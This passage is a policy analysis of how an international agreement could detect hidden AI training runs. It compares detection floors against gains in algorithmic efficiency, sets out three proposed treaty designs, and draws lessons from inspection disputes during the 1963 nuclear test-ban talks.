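A register of training runs also gets longer as its threshold falls. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, developers will have released between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP and between 103 and 306 above 10^25. An international inspectorate could manage these numbers. Projections are much less reliable for smaller models. Epoch AI warns that at thresholds as low as 10^23 FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

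### When better algorithms overtake the floor

A threshold that works today will stop working when a dangerous run becomes small enough to escape detection. If D is the size of such a run today, F is the detection floor and g is the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, this happens after

t = ln(D ÷ F) ÷ ln g

years. In a favourable case for the verifier, a dangerous agent takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, the operator has to hide the whole run, and g is 3. In an unfavourable case, the agent takes 10^25 FLOP, the operator declares 92% of the training as exempt and hides the remaining 8 × 10^23, and g is 16. Neither case is the most extreme possible.

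| Method | Detection floor (FLOP) | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probe on every chip | 3.5 × 10^21 | 9.3 years | 2.0 years |
| Cloud reports | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.3 years | Already overtaken |
| Random chip checks | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.1 years | Already overtaken |
| Grid connections and heat | 10^25 | 2.1 years | Already overtaken |
| Compute accounting | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.8 years | Already overtaken |
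| Satellite photographs | 1.2 × 10^26 | Already overtaken | Already overtaken |

Governments would have to negotiate the agreement, train inspectors and install equipment within these periods. If that took two years, most of the time shown in the favourable column would have passed before the first inspection.

A given improvement in instruments delays the overtaking date by a fixed amount. Lowering the floor tenfold, which might take years of engineering, delays it by 2.1 years if g is 3 and by only ten months if g is 16. Slowing the growth of efficiency could delay it longer. After corresponding with the draft treaty's writers, Rahman assumes that its limits on research would reduce g to about 1.5. At that rate, random chip checks in the favourable case would remain effective for 8.3 years instead of 3.1. The assumption is untested, because nobody has tried a research ban for AI.

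The limit on cluster size has the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that, without limits on research, the cluster size inspectors need to monitor would shrink threefold each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip after two and a half years. The draft warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and says that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

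An agreement could schedule lower limits in advance, so governments wouldn't have to negotiate each one. But every reduction would cover more lawful owners and cause more false alarms, and eventually the legal limit would fall below what inspectors could detect. It might be more honest for the agreement to expire near the overtaking date, so that governments have to decide then whether to renew it.

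### Three designs

Baker and colleagues, MIRI and the AI Futures Project each offer a different answer to how much hidden computing an agreement can tolerate.

| | Baker and colleagues | MIRI | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors oversee | Thousands of chips used for several months | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and runs above 10^22 FLOP | Nearly all AI chips, in data centres that both sides can inspect |
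| Hidden work that the design tolerates | A few times 10^24 FLOP | Runs on up to 16 unregistered H100s, or about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days | Between 6.9 × 10^26 and 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days |
| Who is affected | Mostly large companies and governments | Thousands or tens of thousands of owners | Almost everyone with AI chips |
| What it depends on | Technical checks that are not ready yet | Finding existing chips and restricting research | Declared projects staying far ahead of hidden ones |

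The design by Baker and colleagues is the least intrusive. It leaves small users alone and covers deployment as well as training, so inspectors might notice a dangerous agent when someone runs it on thousands of chips. In the favourable case, a floor of 4 × 10^24 FLOP lasts about 2.9 years.

MIRI sets its limits much lower because it wants to stop training before a dangerous model exists. Once someone has trained one, governments would have to control inference as well. MIRI also argues in its draft treaty that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not from their share of the world's total. By that reasoning, building more lawful data centres does not make a hidden one safer.

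The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite view. It expects some cheating and relies on the declared projects having far more computing power. Its plan would make all AI research public, so a hidden project could use the same methods as everyone else. The plan therefore limits the growth of algorithmic efficiency and lets declared projects advance mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy.

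In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic argued for restricting the publication of advanced AI research, because researchers might still publish an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhumanly capable AI on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that if only the US and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing. Restricting publication would keep the algorithm from smaller groups, but the two rival governments could still cheat.

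A contributor to the scenario suggested limiting the supply of chips instead, which would slow improvements in algorithms, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave fewer chips for a violator to divert, but the declared projects would lose some of the lead that the original plan relies on.

The plan is also meant to be temporary. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says that no agreement can rule out cheating once dangerous AI can be trained on university-grade hardware, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He also worries that the agreement will collapse for political reasons, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. He therefore wants governments to get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two.

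MIRI's point about absolute numbers is more relevant to a law against agentic training, since lawful developers couldn't train agents to stay ahead of a hidden one. The AI Futures Project's reasoning makes more sense if the goal is to prevent a rival from winning a race to superintelligence, since a large lead is itself protection.

Of the three, only MIRI's limits come close to the size of run such a law would need to catch. They are also the hardest to enforce and place the greatest burden on small lawful owners. Governments could start with the design by Baker and colleagues and tighten it later, but in the unfavourable case the dangerous runs would already be too small for it to detect.

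### Three inspections or seven

Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect some suspicious sites on the other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

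A simple calculation supports him. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. They would have a 6% chance of finding the test with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. Either chance might deter a government that feared being caught, but wouldn't reassure a government that expected others to cheat. Inspectors would improve their chances by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but the calculation still wouldn't show what chance of detection was high enough.

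The number of visits was one obstacle, and the sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection. An AI agreement could make the same compromise by covering only runs above 10^26 FLOP. It would probably be much easier to negotiate, but it would leave out most of the hidden agentic training that the hypothetical law is meant to stop.

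An AI agreement would probably also have to limit the number of inspections. Rahman puts American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities at 18 a year between 2011 and 2022. If 1,000 clusters produced 365 false alarms a year, 18 visits would cover about 5% of them. The verifier would have to resolve the rest remotely or persuade governments to accept many more visits than they did for nuclear weapons.

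Opponents of the test ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was a real possibility, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions that most favored a cheating state, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the trick and the consequences of being caught. Negotiators could have the same argument about algorithmic efficiency. Someone who assumes that g is 60 can call almost any detection floor useless, while someone who assumes 3 can say the same floor will last for years.

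Daley argues that asking for more evidence can make agreement harder, because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other side's secrets. A government that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. The rival's politicians then demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access. Secure hardware that reveals only whether a site passed its checks might ease the problem, but Daley doubts that anyone has shown it would work across a whole verification regime against a hostile state.

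He recommends that governments test the methods together before they settle their negotiating positions, with agreed assumptions about how a violator would behave, disclosed funding and independent replication. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators would have much less time, because even in the favourable case a detection floor of 10^25 FLOP lasts only about two years.
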